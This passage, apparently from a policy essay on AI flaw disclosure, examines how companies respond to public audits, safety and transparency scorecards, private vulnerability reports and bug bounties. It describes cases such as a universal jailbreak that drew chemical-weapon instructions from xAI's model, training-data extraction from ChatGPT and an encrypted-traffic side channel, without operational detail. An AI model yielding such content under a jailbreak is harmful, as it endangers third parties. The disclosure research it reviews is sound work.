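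A company that runs its model on its own servers can update it for all users at once, so it mostly avoids the weeks that browser makers spend shipping a patch. This argues for shorter embargoes. But if a model's weights are downloadable, the developer can't recall or update the copies people already have. After someone publishes a working attack on such a model, the extra harm may continue indefinitely, and an embargo of any length only postpones it.

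There is also more than one vendor. In the model, publication puts pressure on the company whose product is faulty. But when the same weakness affects most chatbots, customers upset by the news have no better product to switch to, and r may be close to zero for each company. A comparison that shows large differences between products, like the ranking by Mock and colleagues, can restore the pressure, because parents and schools can then switch to a higher-ranked product and the companies near the bottom could lose customers.

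## Follow-up measurements after companies were named in public

In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit that compared face-analysis software from three named companies, Microsoft, IBM and Megvii (a Chinese company that sells its product as Face++). Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested the same products again, along with two that the first audit had left out. This follow-up is the closest thing to a test of public naming, although it lacks one measurement that a proper test would need.

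### The audit and the re-test

Gender Shades tested three products on a narrow task, labelling a photographed face "male" or "female". The test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, contains 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Women make up 44.6% of it, and people with darker skin 46.4%. In some other test sets of the time, only about 5% of the faces had darker skin, so a product could misclassify most of those faces and still get an excellent overall score. In May 2017 all three products were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but did badly on darker-skinned women.

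The auditors followed a form of coordinated disclosure. On 19 December 2017 they sent the paper to the three companies, with all company names removed, and told them when it would appear. On 9 February 2018 *The New York Times* reported the results and named the companies. Buolamwini presented the paper at a conference on 24 February, and the public launch also included a video and a website for people who would not read a technical paper.

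Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on 21 August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, a small face-recognition company.

| Company | Named in the audit? | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Same, August 2018 | Overall error, May 2017 | Same, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
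| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% | Not measured | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% | Not measured | 8.7% |

Error rates for darker-skinned women fell at all the named companies, by between 17.7 percentage points (IBM) and 30.4 (Face++). Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for the same group. The benchmark includes 271 darker-skinned women, so Amazon misclassified 85 of them, while Microsoft, one of the named companies, went from about 56 errors to 4. The choice of photographs can't explain differences that large.

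IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. These counts must start from the private notice in December, which puts IBM's release on 23 February, the day before the conference where Buolamwini showed IBM's new results. Counting from the newspaper story would put the release in mid-April, after the conference. IBM released its new version only two weeks after the public naming, so it had probably done much of the work before then.

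### Whether naming caused the improvement

IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, which is good evidence that the audit influenced them. It is harder to say how much they would have improved without it.

The usual way to find out is to take the improvement at the named companies and subtract the improvement at the unnamed ones over the same period. The named companies improved on darker-skinned women by 22.5 points on average. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on the benchmark in 2017, so the second number is missing. But some values are more plausible than others:

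| Assumed average error at Amazon and Kairos in May 2017 | Their improvement by August 2018 | What remains for naming to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (the average of the named companies) | 3 points | 19 points |
| 40% | 13 points | 9 points |
| 49% | 22 points | Nothing |

The effect would disappear entirely only if the two unnamed products had started out about as inaccurate as a coin toss. That is possible, but none of the three products the auditors measured at the start came close to that. Naming the companies, or the notice that came with it, probably had some effect, which could be anywhere from modest to very large.

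Five companies is also a very small sample. If naming made no difference and the five simply had different error rates in August 2018, there would be a one in ten chance that the three named companies had the three lowest rates.

The audit also had some effect on the two comparison companies. Raji and Buolamwini chose Kairos because its chief executive had engaged with Gender Shades in public, and Amazon after news that police were using its face recognition and that the company was promoting it for that purpose. Kairos knew about the problem and seemed to take it seriously, but nobody had published its own error rate, and six months later it still misclassified more than a fifth of the darker-skinned women. General awareness of a problem may prompt less change than a published error rate that names the company. But Kairos was also much smaller than Microsoft or IBM and may have lacked the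 data or staff for a quick repair.

All three named companies received both a private notice and public exposure, and the study includes no company that received only one. This is the bigger difficulty for a researcher choosing between the two strategies. IBM's timing suggests that the private notice mattered, but the notice came with a publication date, so it was never purely private. The result supports coordinated disclosure as a package but doesn't show which part was effective.

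Naming several competitors at once may have put additional pressure on them. Raji and Buolamwini argue that once one company responds, the others have to follow or look worse by comparison. An audit of a single company would not create this pressure, nor would a study that kept the vendors anonymous, as earlier studies had.

### Whether the companies fixed only what the audit tested

The companies did not have the benchmark during these months, so they could not train on its photographs. But the Gender Shades paper contained enough information for a company to rebuild the test, and IBM made its own version. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that the new products may be overfitted to this kind of photograph and might do worse on others.

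They also warn against assuming that better gender classification means better face recognition. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms, covering most of the industry, on whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, and African American women often had the highest rates. A false match can lead police to the wrong person. Gender Shades had not tested this task, so the repairs companies made after it are not evidence that they had solved the problem of false matches.

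One of the repairs caused a new problem. To get more varied training data, IBM assembled a collection called Diversity in Faces from Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to appear in a face-recognition dataset. An audit that publishes a single error rate encourages a company to lower that rate, and the company may do so in a way that worsens something the audit did not measure.

### What the companies replied, and what became of the products

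IBM reported a 3.46% error rate on darker-skinned women for its new version, while the follow-up found 16.97%. The figures differ because IBM counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence, while the auditors counted every answer. Both figures can be correct, but a customer who uses every answer will see an error rate closer to the auditors' figure. An auditor who wants a company to accept the result should probably report both.

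Microsoft said it had changed its training data and its testing. Of the companies, Megvii said the least in English, but Raji and Buolamwini did not search the Chinese press.

Amazon disputed the follow-up when it appeared in January 2019. Matt Wood, an executive in its cloud division, objected that the auditors had used an outdated version of the product, and that a test of gender classification doesn't measure how accurately the software identifies people, which was what police wanted it for. The second objection has some force because the two tasks differ, but the NIST results soon showed serious disparities in identification too. The first objection is weaker. A later version may well have been better, but the auditors had tested the version Amazon offered customers in August 2018.

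Politics affected the products' later history more than error rates did. Civil rights groups, Amazon shareholders and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited Gender Shades in letters about face recognition, and several American cities restricted or banned its use by government. In June 2020, during the protests over racial justice, IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until Congress passed a law. The audit had given critics a number to quote, but it took a national protest movement two years later to bring about these withdrawals. The improvement in accuracy by the summer of 2018 satisfied researchers who wanted only a more accurate product, but it was irrelevant or even unhelpful to anyone who objected to police face recognition at any level of accuracy, because it removed one of the arguments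 against the product.

### The AI Safety Index

Scorecards cover a company's general conduct instead of one error rate. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fourth edition of a rating that began in December 2024. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

For each edition, the institute's staff collect public evidence and send the companies a questionnaire. A panel of outside experts then grades each company in six domains, such as risk assessment and current harms, using American school grades from A (4 points) to F (0 points). The reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator within a domain, and the institute averages their grades. The institute cannot check what the companies say about themselves and has to assume that official reports are true.

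| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not rated | Not rated | 0.33 |
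| Average of the seven companies in all three editions | 1.40 | 1.64 | 1.47 |

The grades were even lower in the first edition. United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert Tech Giants Fail Crucial Safety Test* lists a C for Anthropic, a D+ for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a D- for xAI and an F for Meta. So most companies improved at first, but after a year and a half of public grading the average is only slightly above its July 2025 level.

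The letter grades make some changes look bigger than they are. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C in July 2026 because its score fell by 0.03 points. Ranks can mislead in the same way. In December 2025, only 0.07 points separated xAI in fourth place from Meta in sixth.

The number of indicators grew from 33 to 35 to 37, so some of the change in scores could come from the criteria. In the latest edition, however, the new indicators don't explain the changes for xAI and Meta. Both indicators, on safety incidents and on military use, belong to the domain of current harms, where xAI already had an F. xAI's score fell because its grades dropped in four domains whose indicators had stayed the same. Meta's grade for current harms got worse, but its grades improved in those same four domains.

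The change from July to December 2025 is harder to interpret. The information sharing domain went from six indicators to ten, and DeepSeek's grade there rose from an F to a C-. Seven months later, with the same ten indicators, it fell to a D-. DeepSeek's total score almost tripled and then more than halved, and the company's conduct is unlikely to have changed that much in a year.

Changes in the panel may account for some of this. Six experts graded in July 2025, eight in December and seven in July 2026, and four experts served on all three panels. Between the last two editions, two reviewers left and one joined. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the average for the six who stayed. The institute could make the comparison much more convincing by publishing that average.

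#### Did the companies respond to their grades?

The clearest responses concern the questionnaire itself. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic and Google DeepMind to publish their whistleblower policies in full. In December, it credited both companies with completing the questionnaire and sharing details of those policies. Anthropic also promised to release a public version. Meta, which had not answered the questionnaire in December, did so in 2026. The companies made these disclosures because the institute asked for them. But answering the questionnaire is one of the index's indicators, so a company can raise its grade a little without changing its products. The threat of a bad grade also does not always get a response. In 2026, xAI failed to reply for the first time, and the number of respondents stayed at five, although the index covered nine companies instead of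 eight.

Other advice had no visible effect. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute told Zhipu AI to publish the safety framework it had promised at a summit in Seoul, and told DeepSeek to write one. A year later, neither company had published a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or expanded theirs, but American and European legal deadlines were approaching, which explains the changes at least as well as the grades do.

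The July 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index advised DeepSeek to fix its "extreme jailbreak vulnerability" before its next release. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) omitted the two earlier tests of resistance to attack from its indicators, so the later grades don't show whether DeepSeek fixed the problem or ignored it.

Some of the best-rated companies even moved in the direction that the index criticises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the July results as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. The reviewers complained of "moving goalposts". Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose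 from a C+ to a B- over the same seven months, presumably because the document had improved in other respects, and an average over many practices can hide the loss of the one that a critic cares about most.

The institute also campaigns for regulation, and it announced the December grades under the title *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. This doesn't make the grades wrong, since the outside reviewers assign them, but a company can dismiss a bad grade as advocacy. It could not easily do that with an error rate that anyone can reproduce.

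### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A university team runs the other long series. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes its third and latest edition. The index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, such as how much energy they used to train their main model or whether they promise not to sue good-faith researchers, with one point for each satisfactory answer. Two people score every question independently, and in 2025 they agreed 89.4% of the time. This method leaves less room for opinion than a panel's grades, but it measures only openness, so a company could score very well by describing a dangerous product in full detail.

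The first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, relied on information that ten companies had already made public. The highest scores ranged from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. For the second edition, in May 2024, the team asked companies to write their own reports, and 14 did. In 2025 it contacted 23 companies, but only seven wrote reports. The team wrote reports for six others that it considered too important to leave out.

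| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average of these six | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| Average of all companies in the edition | 37 | 58 | 41 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the change of method, because companies could now put new information into their reports and earn points for it. This would make the comparison worthless in most studies, but here new disclosure was partly what the index was meant to produce. Companies disclosed new information on 16.6 questions on average. Some of it was trivial, such as a statement that a company had not used human workers to create its training data, but several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used for training. Even without a comparison group,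 it is clear that the index caused these disclosures, because the companies wrote the reports for the index and had no other reason to write them.

The fall in 2025 is hard to interpret because a company that disclosed exactly as much as the year before could easily have lost points. The team replaced or changed all but nine of its questions and made many of them harder. For example, in earlier editions a company could earn a point for saying that its language model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities that it deliberately trained.

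However, some companies became more secretive. Wan and colleagues compared answers to the same questions and found that OpenAI no longer named the company that supplied its computing power, and that AI21 Labs no longer gave the size of its training data or the energy it used. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. These examples are better evidence of a decline than the 17-point drop in the average.

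Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that 30% of contacted companies agreed to write a report, down from 74%. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer. Reports written by companies scored about twice as high as those the Index's team wrote for companies that refused. Part of this gap exists because secretive companies are also less likely to cooperate. Companies that wrote reports scored 4.6 points, against 3.5 for the others, on six questions that anyone could answer from a company's public products and documents. The rest of the gap probably comes from information that only the company could supply.

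Companies could also reply to their draft scores, and doing so added 9.7 points on average. Mistral, which did neither, fell from 55 points to 18. It had also switched from a model with downloadable weights to a closed one, so its score reflects both a real change of policy and a refusal to take part.

#### Who improved, and why

Wan and colleagues believe the index can improve companies' incentives, and they point to IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. IBM rose from 64 points to 95 between the last two editions, and Writer from 56 to 72. AI21 Labs fell over the same period but remains far above its first score. All three sell mainly to other businesses, which often want to know what is in a model before building on it, and IBM advertises its models to them as trustworthy, so a high score helps these companies sell. This fits the disclosure model, in which exposure works best when the people who read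 about it can buy from another company.

The largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ended up in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid the embarrassment of ranking near the bottom but gain little from ranking near the top. If so, a scorecard can pull the worst large companies up to the average but will have little effect on them after that. Google, for instance, declined to say how much computing power it used because competitors might learn from the answer, and no plausible amount of bad press would outweigh that concern.

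The index may do more through legislation. Wan and colleagues report that policymakers drew on the 2023 edition for the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act and for a bill in the US Congress. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, a subject most companies had stayed silent about in all three editions. The team expected this requirement to raise scores from 2026 on. An increase would be a success for the index in one sense, but the companies would be responding to a legal penalty.

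### The missing comparison group

Both scorecards try to cover every important company, so there are no similar unrated companies to compare the rated ones with. The nearest substitute is companies being scored for the first time. In the 2025 transparency index, the four first-time companies averaged 21.5 points, and the nine scored before averaged 49. The pattern is the same in the AI Safety Index, which added DeepSeek in July 2025, Alibaba Cloud in December and Mistral in July 2026. Each finished last in its first edition.

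This could mean that companies improve once someone starts to rate them, or that both teams started with the companies that were already more open. None of the newcomers just mentioned filled in a report or a questionnaire. As with Amazon and Kairos in 2018, nobody had measured the newcomers earlier, so nobody knows whether they had been improving.

An auditor could avoid this with little extra work by including a few companies in the first round of tests that the report won't name, then retesting all the companies. If Buolamwini and Gebru had also tested Amazon's and Kairos's software on their photographs in May 2017, the size of the effect would be much less uncertain. The ethical objection is that the auditor would know about a flaw in the unnamed products and not warn their users. A fairer version would privately notify all the companies at the start, then publicly name them in two groups,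 in random order, a few months apart. Any difference between the groups would then show what publicity adds to a private report, which Gender Shades couldn't measure.

Even the simpler kind of follow-up is very rare for language models. Common Sense Media updates its chatbot ratings, and researchers often compare old and new versions of a model, but very few have published re-tests that follow a named audit and include companies it left out. Comparing versions isn't enough to show that an audit caused a change. Nepal and colleagues found that newer OpenAI models were quicker to stop recommending outside help, though no published audit had prompted this, and a change in the opposite direction could happen just as easily without one. The study of teenage users by Mock and colleagues would be a good place to start, because companies can't train their models on its unpublished scenarios before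 a re-test.

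## What happened to problems reported privately

In 2025, two Microsoft researchers found that anyone able to watch the encrypted traffic between a chatbot and its user, such as an internet provider or a government, could often tell whether the user was asking about a particular topic. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) reports that they privately notified 28 language model providers in June 2025 and waited until November to publish. The outcomes of private reports rarely become public, so the paper's record of the responses is the closest thing available to a count of how companies respond.

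### One flaw and many companies

By November, four companies had fixed the flaw. Some of the others declined, for various reasons, and several never answered despite repeated reminders. McDonald and Bar Or do not say how many were in either group or name the companies.

The number of companies the researchers contacted is uncertain. They tested 28 models from only 11 companies, so "28 providers" may mean 28 models. They also thank Meta, which was not one of the 11, for its help, so they presumably contacted at least 12 companies. The share that fixed the flaw within five months was therefore between one in seven and one in three.

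The test results show how exposed each company was before any fix. The score measures how well a program could pick out conversations about the legality of money laundering, where 100% is perfect.

| Company running the models | Highest score among its models | Fix reported by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 100.0% | September |
| Microsoft | 99.9% | October |
| xAI | 99.9% | August |
| Groq | 99.7% | None |
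| DeepSeek | 99.4% | None |
| Alibaba | 99.1% | None |
| OpenAI | 98.9% | August |
| Lambda | 97.8% | None |
| Anthropic | 91.2% | None |
| Google | 84.0% | None |
| Amazon | 77.5% | None |

Anthropic, Google and Amazon may have had a fair reason not to act, since their models leaked less. But Groq, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Lambda were about as exposed as the four companies that fixed the flaw. The flaw and the researchers were the same in every case, so the responses probably differed because of the companies themselves. Reporting to only one company couldn't show this, because a poor response might be due to a weak report or a trivial flaw.

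A product with a reported fix may still be less safe than a competitor without one. On one Microsoft-hosted model, the new protection lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, which McDonald and Bar Or think is enough to make the attack impractical for now. The same type of program scored 87.9% against Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which had no dedicated fix. The comparison is rough because the researchers collected the data at different times.

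The case offers some support for the constructive strategy. A team at Ben-Gurion University had already published a related weakness in 2024. Cloudflare, which also hosts AI models, reports in *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* that it worked with the team through its public bug bounty and fixed the problem. OpenAI and Microsoft added a similar defence only after McDonald and Bar Or contacted them more than a year later, so publication alone had evidently not been enough. However, McDonald and Bar Or's attack differed from the earlier one, and they went on to publish it, so we can't tell what a purely private report would have achieved.

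McDonald and Bar Or also had more influence than most researchers. Microsoft's security response centre helped them notify the other companies, but some never replied. Microsoft, their own employer, was the last of the four to deploy a fix. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes an earlier case involving several vendors. Boucher and colleagues reported a flaw in commercial language software but received little response, and most of the vendors did not fix it at the time.

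### Reports to a single company

In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. The email went to the address xAI gives for problems with its models. It contained screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that xAI sent only an automated reply.

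Their essay appeared ten months later, but they do not say whether the jailbreak still worked by then. xAI may have ignored the email or fixed the problem without telling the person who found it. Anyone who reports a flaw privately can learn more by repeating the test at fixed intervals and keeping the results, whether or not the company answers.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave have often had to contact people they knew on the relevant teams to draw attention to a finding. Most researchers do not have such contacts. Better access gets a report read, but disputes between Gleave's group, FAR.AI, and the developers over severity and timing suggest that it gives the researcher little say over the repair.

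Two older disclosures by Nicholas Carlini, Milad Nasr and their colleagues went more smoothly. In 2023 they found a way to make ChatGPT reveal passages from its training data, some containing personal information. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later. They warned that blocking their method would not solve the underlying problem, which was that the model had memorised the text. In 2024 they showed that an ordinary customer could recover some of the internal parameters of commercial models. They told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their services in response.

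Several members of these teams worked at Google, so they were not unknown outsiders either. The 2024 flaw also exposed the companies' trade secrets, which gave them a strong reason to fix it without public pressure, as the economic model of disclosure predicts.

### Whether fear of liability explains the silence

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some companies leave reports unanswered because they fear lawsuits. Suppose someone uses a model to injure people, and the victims sue its developer for negligence. Their case is stronger if they can prove the developer knew about the danger. A written reply to a jailbreak report could supply that proof, so a cautious lawyer might prefer that nobody replies.

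Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's records of its models' risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". They also point to SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm. OpenAI testified in support of the bill in April 2026 but backed away after public criticism. Anthropic lobbied against it.

The incentive is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. OpenAI's support for the bill shows that the company cares about liability, but it doesn't show that anyone there ignored a report because of it. Staying silent also gives a company little protection, since the researcher keeps a copy of the email and an automated reply is evidence that it arrived. A judge or jury might well think worse of a company that never answered a warning than of one that answered and tried to fix the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic could face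 the same lawsuits, yet both pay people to send them reports. Understaffing would explain xAI's automated reply just as well.

Liability also gives companies a reason to fix flaws. In the worked example above, if the company bore all of the harm instead of one ninth, it would repair the flaw on day 30 instead of day 90. A law that capped liability might make companies more willing to acknowledge reports but less eager to act on them. Lawmakers could avoid this tradeoff by preventing plaintiffs from using a company's quick acknowledgement of a report as evidence, while leaving the company liable if it then did nothing.

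### Which reports companies accept

Piao and colleagues searched for a public channel for reporting problems at 264 companies that build AI products and found none at 96 of them (36%). Another 40% ran bug bounties, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 8% offered little more than a contact address. Only 8% of the companies that develop models had no channel, but about half of these developers did not mention AI flaws in their rules.

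When companies did mention AI flaws, they accepted some types much more readily than others:

| Type of flaw | Times company rules mention it | Times they accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 9 |
| Copying of the model itself | 10 | 9 |
| Prompt injection (planted instructions that hijack a model) | 14 | 10 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 |
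| Hallucinations (false statements by the model) | 7 | 1 |

Companies readily accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security holes or threaten their own property, but they are least interested in flaws in what the model says. Yet most of the 320 public incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these companies concerned content safety. A report on bad crisis advice to teenagers would count as harmful output, a category that companies excluded more often than they accepted.

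The companies give several reasons for these exclusions. Eight of them require a measurable security impact, and seven say that the behaviour is normal for a language model. Meta excludes problems that nobody can reproduce consistently. OpenAI says that some problems "cannot be fixed directly". These objections make sense for a bounty, since a company needs to decide which reports to reward. They are weaker reasons for having no reporting channel, because a company can record and investigate a report without paying for it.

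Google has explained its position in the most detail, saying that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that a complete fix may be impossible. Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier* adds that people should report unsafe content through the feedback buttons in its products. These automatically record details such as the model version and the context, which its safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. SecurityWeek reports that Google does reward some attacks, including those that change a victim's data, leak private information or steal a model's parameters.

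Google is right that a screenshot without the model version is hard to investigate. But the argument that a jailbreak affects just the user's own session works only for harmless jailbreaks. If a user gets rude language out of a chatbot, nobody else is affected, whereas instructions for a weapon put other people at risk.

The feedback buttons also don't accept the kind of report a researcher would want to send. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that they could label an answer as unsafe but could not describe the method that produced it. They received no acknowledgement and had no way to track the report. Another form, for illegal content, came with a warning that Google might take no action. Mock and colleagues' study of teenage users would be just as hard to report with the buttons, because its main result is a failure rate over thousands of conversations and each button press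 concerns one answer.

In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google announced plans to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks and to develop ways of judging their impact. The grants may produce useful research, but they don't help someone who has already found a jailbreak and has not received one.

### What researchers agree to when they join a bounty

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks that produce dangerous biological information, and both require an NDA. OpenAI now offers $50,000, double its previous reward, and in July 2026 it turned a temporary bounty into a permanent private programme. Applicants state their affiliation and experience, and OpenAI chooses whom to admit. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty and refers researchers to these private programmes.

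Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Participants get free access to a test version of the company's most advanced model and a set of harmful questions that the jailbreak must get the model to answer. Anthropic grades the answers with an internal rubric and decides the reward at its discretion.

Participants may tell others that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's permission to reveal any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", or any information about the models they tested. Anthropic may indefinitely use and publish everything they submit. If a participant finds a serious flaw and Anthropic takes a year to fix it, only Anthropic can decide whether the public hears about the delay.

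Anthropic says the NDA protects the programme's confidentiality, which hardly explains why the programme needs to be confidential. There are better arguments for secrecy. The test questions are themselves dangerous, details of the safeguards could help an attacker, and even a jailbreak that no longer works may suggest a variant that does. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that NDAs continue to cover full prompts and harmful answers, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a set period has passed. They also want exceptions for reporting problems to governments and other affected companies.

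Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether a participant who has reported a transferable jailbreak to one company under an NDA may currently warn other companies. If they may not, the NDA protects the first company's secrets but leaves its competitors' users at risk.

NDAs can also discourage people from reporting at all. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when the organisation may not pay. Most reactions to OpenAI's biology bounty on the forum Hacker News were critical, and one person with relevant interests called an NDA "a lot to ask". A few forum comments are weak evidence of how many skilled researchers NDAs deter.

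#### Anthropic's more open channels

Anthropic treats other kinds of flaws differently. In 2026 the US government suspended access to the company's model Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, reportedly because of a jailbreak that affected cybersecurity. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic concluded that the industry had no consistent way to assess jailbreaks. When the company restored the model, it opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks in it.

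| | Biology bounty | Cyber jailbreak channel |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Payment | Up to $35,000 | None |
| NDA | Yes | No |
| Publication | Only with Anthropic's permission | Allowed once the timing is coordinated |
| Reports to other affected companies | Unclear | Allowed |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because the suspension gave Anthropic a strong reason to show it could handle reports well. The timing supports this explanation. But biological information may also justify more secrecy than cyber flaws, since defenders often need details of a cyberattack to protect themselves, while few people can protect themselves against a pathogen by reading about it. Both explanations could be true. If pressure was the main cause, the open channel is partly an achievement of the critical strategy, although the pressure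 came from a government rather than a campaign group.

Anthropic also published a draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The grade depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic can raise the calculated grade but not lower it. Researchers can therefore calculate a grade themselves and object if Anthropic's is lower, which they can't do for the biology bounty because its rubric is unpublished.

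A public jailbreak gets the maximum score for being easy to find, while one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can get zero. This is a sensible way to measure danger, but it means that publishing a flaw can raise its official severity. A company that reports its average grade will therefore look better if researchers stay silent.

For ordinary security holes, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) promises an acknowledgement within three business days and supports researchers' right to publish. It asks them to wait for written notice before publishing, but does not say how long this may take. The policy does not cover jailbreaks, although Anthropic invites people to email them to its user safety team. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore slightly overstate the problem when they write that people outside the bounties have nowhere safe to disclose a jailbreak for biological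 or chemical weapons. These people can email the user safety team, but the promises of a quick reply and eventual publication do not clearly apply to such reports.

Anthropic is less patient when it reports flaws to other companies. It will apply limits of 30 and 45 days from 2027, and in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* it reserves the right to release details earlier if this would help defenders stop ongoing attacks. A jailbreak is often harder to fix than a software bug, so a longer period for Anthropic's own models would be reasonable, but that does not explain why an NDA has to cover the jailbreak after it is fixed.

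### One report for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues wanted to make it easier to notify every company that a flaw affects, so they first compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and AI incident databases. Three let people report anonymously, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms had between seven and 53 fields.

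Between June and August 2025 the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people from AI developers. Some of the experts were security researchers who tested early versions of a new reporting form with real flaws they had found. Senders wanted a short form, while recipients wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem. Developers, for example, need to know whether a flaw appeared on their website, through their programming interface or inside another company's product.

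The resulting tool, FLARE-AI, begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The tool does not accept reports of such material, because possessing the evidence may be illegal. It directs people to the proper authorities instead. For other flaws, the answers determine which questions appear next. Six fields are required, and a researcher can fill in up to 30.

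The researcher then names the affected models, and FLARE-AI suggests recipients, such as the developers, CERT/CC and incident databases. The tool converts the answers into a standard file that each recipient's software can read. The researcher can remove recipients, or download the file and send it directly. By default, the tool does not keep a copy.

In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) described the newly launched tool on 1 July 2026 as a working demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Researchers still had to send the file to any other organisation themselves. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate that notifying a dozen organisations through separate forms could take a day or more, so even the demo may save time.

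No one has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. It should help most when a company would fix a flaw but never hears about it, and it can do little when a company doesn't respond to reports. McDonald and Bar Or had already notified every provider on their list, with a large company's help, and some providers still did nothing. FLARE-AI would have saved the two researchers paperwork, but probably wouldn't have changed that result.

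### The reports that nobody counts

A company may fix a flaw without announcing it, and a researcher who has signed an NDA can't announce it either. A researcher who gets no answer may give up. MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* quotes Longpre as saying that some people never report a flaw because they fear a ban or prosecution for breaking a product's terms of use.

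Public accounts of the same case can differ. McDonald and Bar Or's paper mentions the companies that declined or never answered. Microsoft's announcement of the same research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), names only the four that fixed the flaw and praises an "industry-wide response". A reader who saw only the announcement would conclude that private reporting had worked almost perfectly.

Private reporting can seem much more or less effective than it is, depending on which outcomes become public. Suppose researchers send 100 private reports and companies fix half of the flaws. If 20 researchers complain publicly about unfixed flaws and only five repairs become known, private reporting seems to work 20% of the time. If companies instead announce 20 repairs and only five researchers complain, it seems to work 80% of the time. The true rate is 50% in both cases, but readers couldn't work that out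 from the public record.

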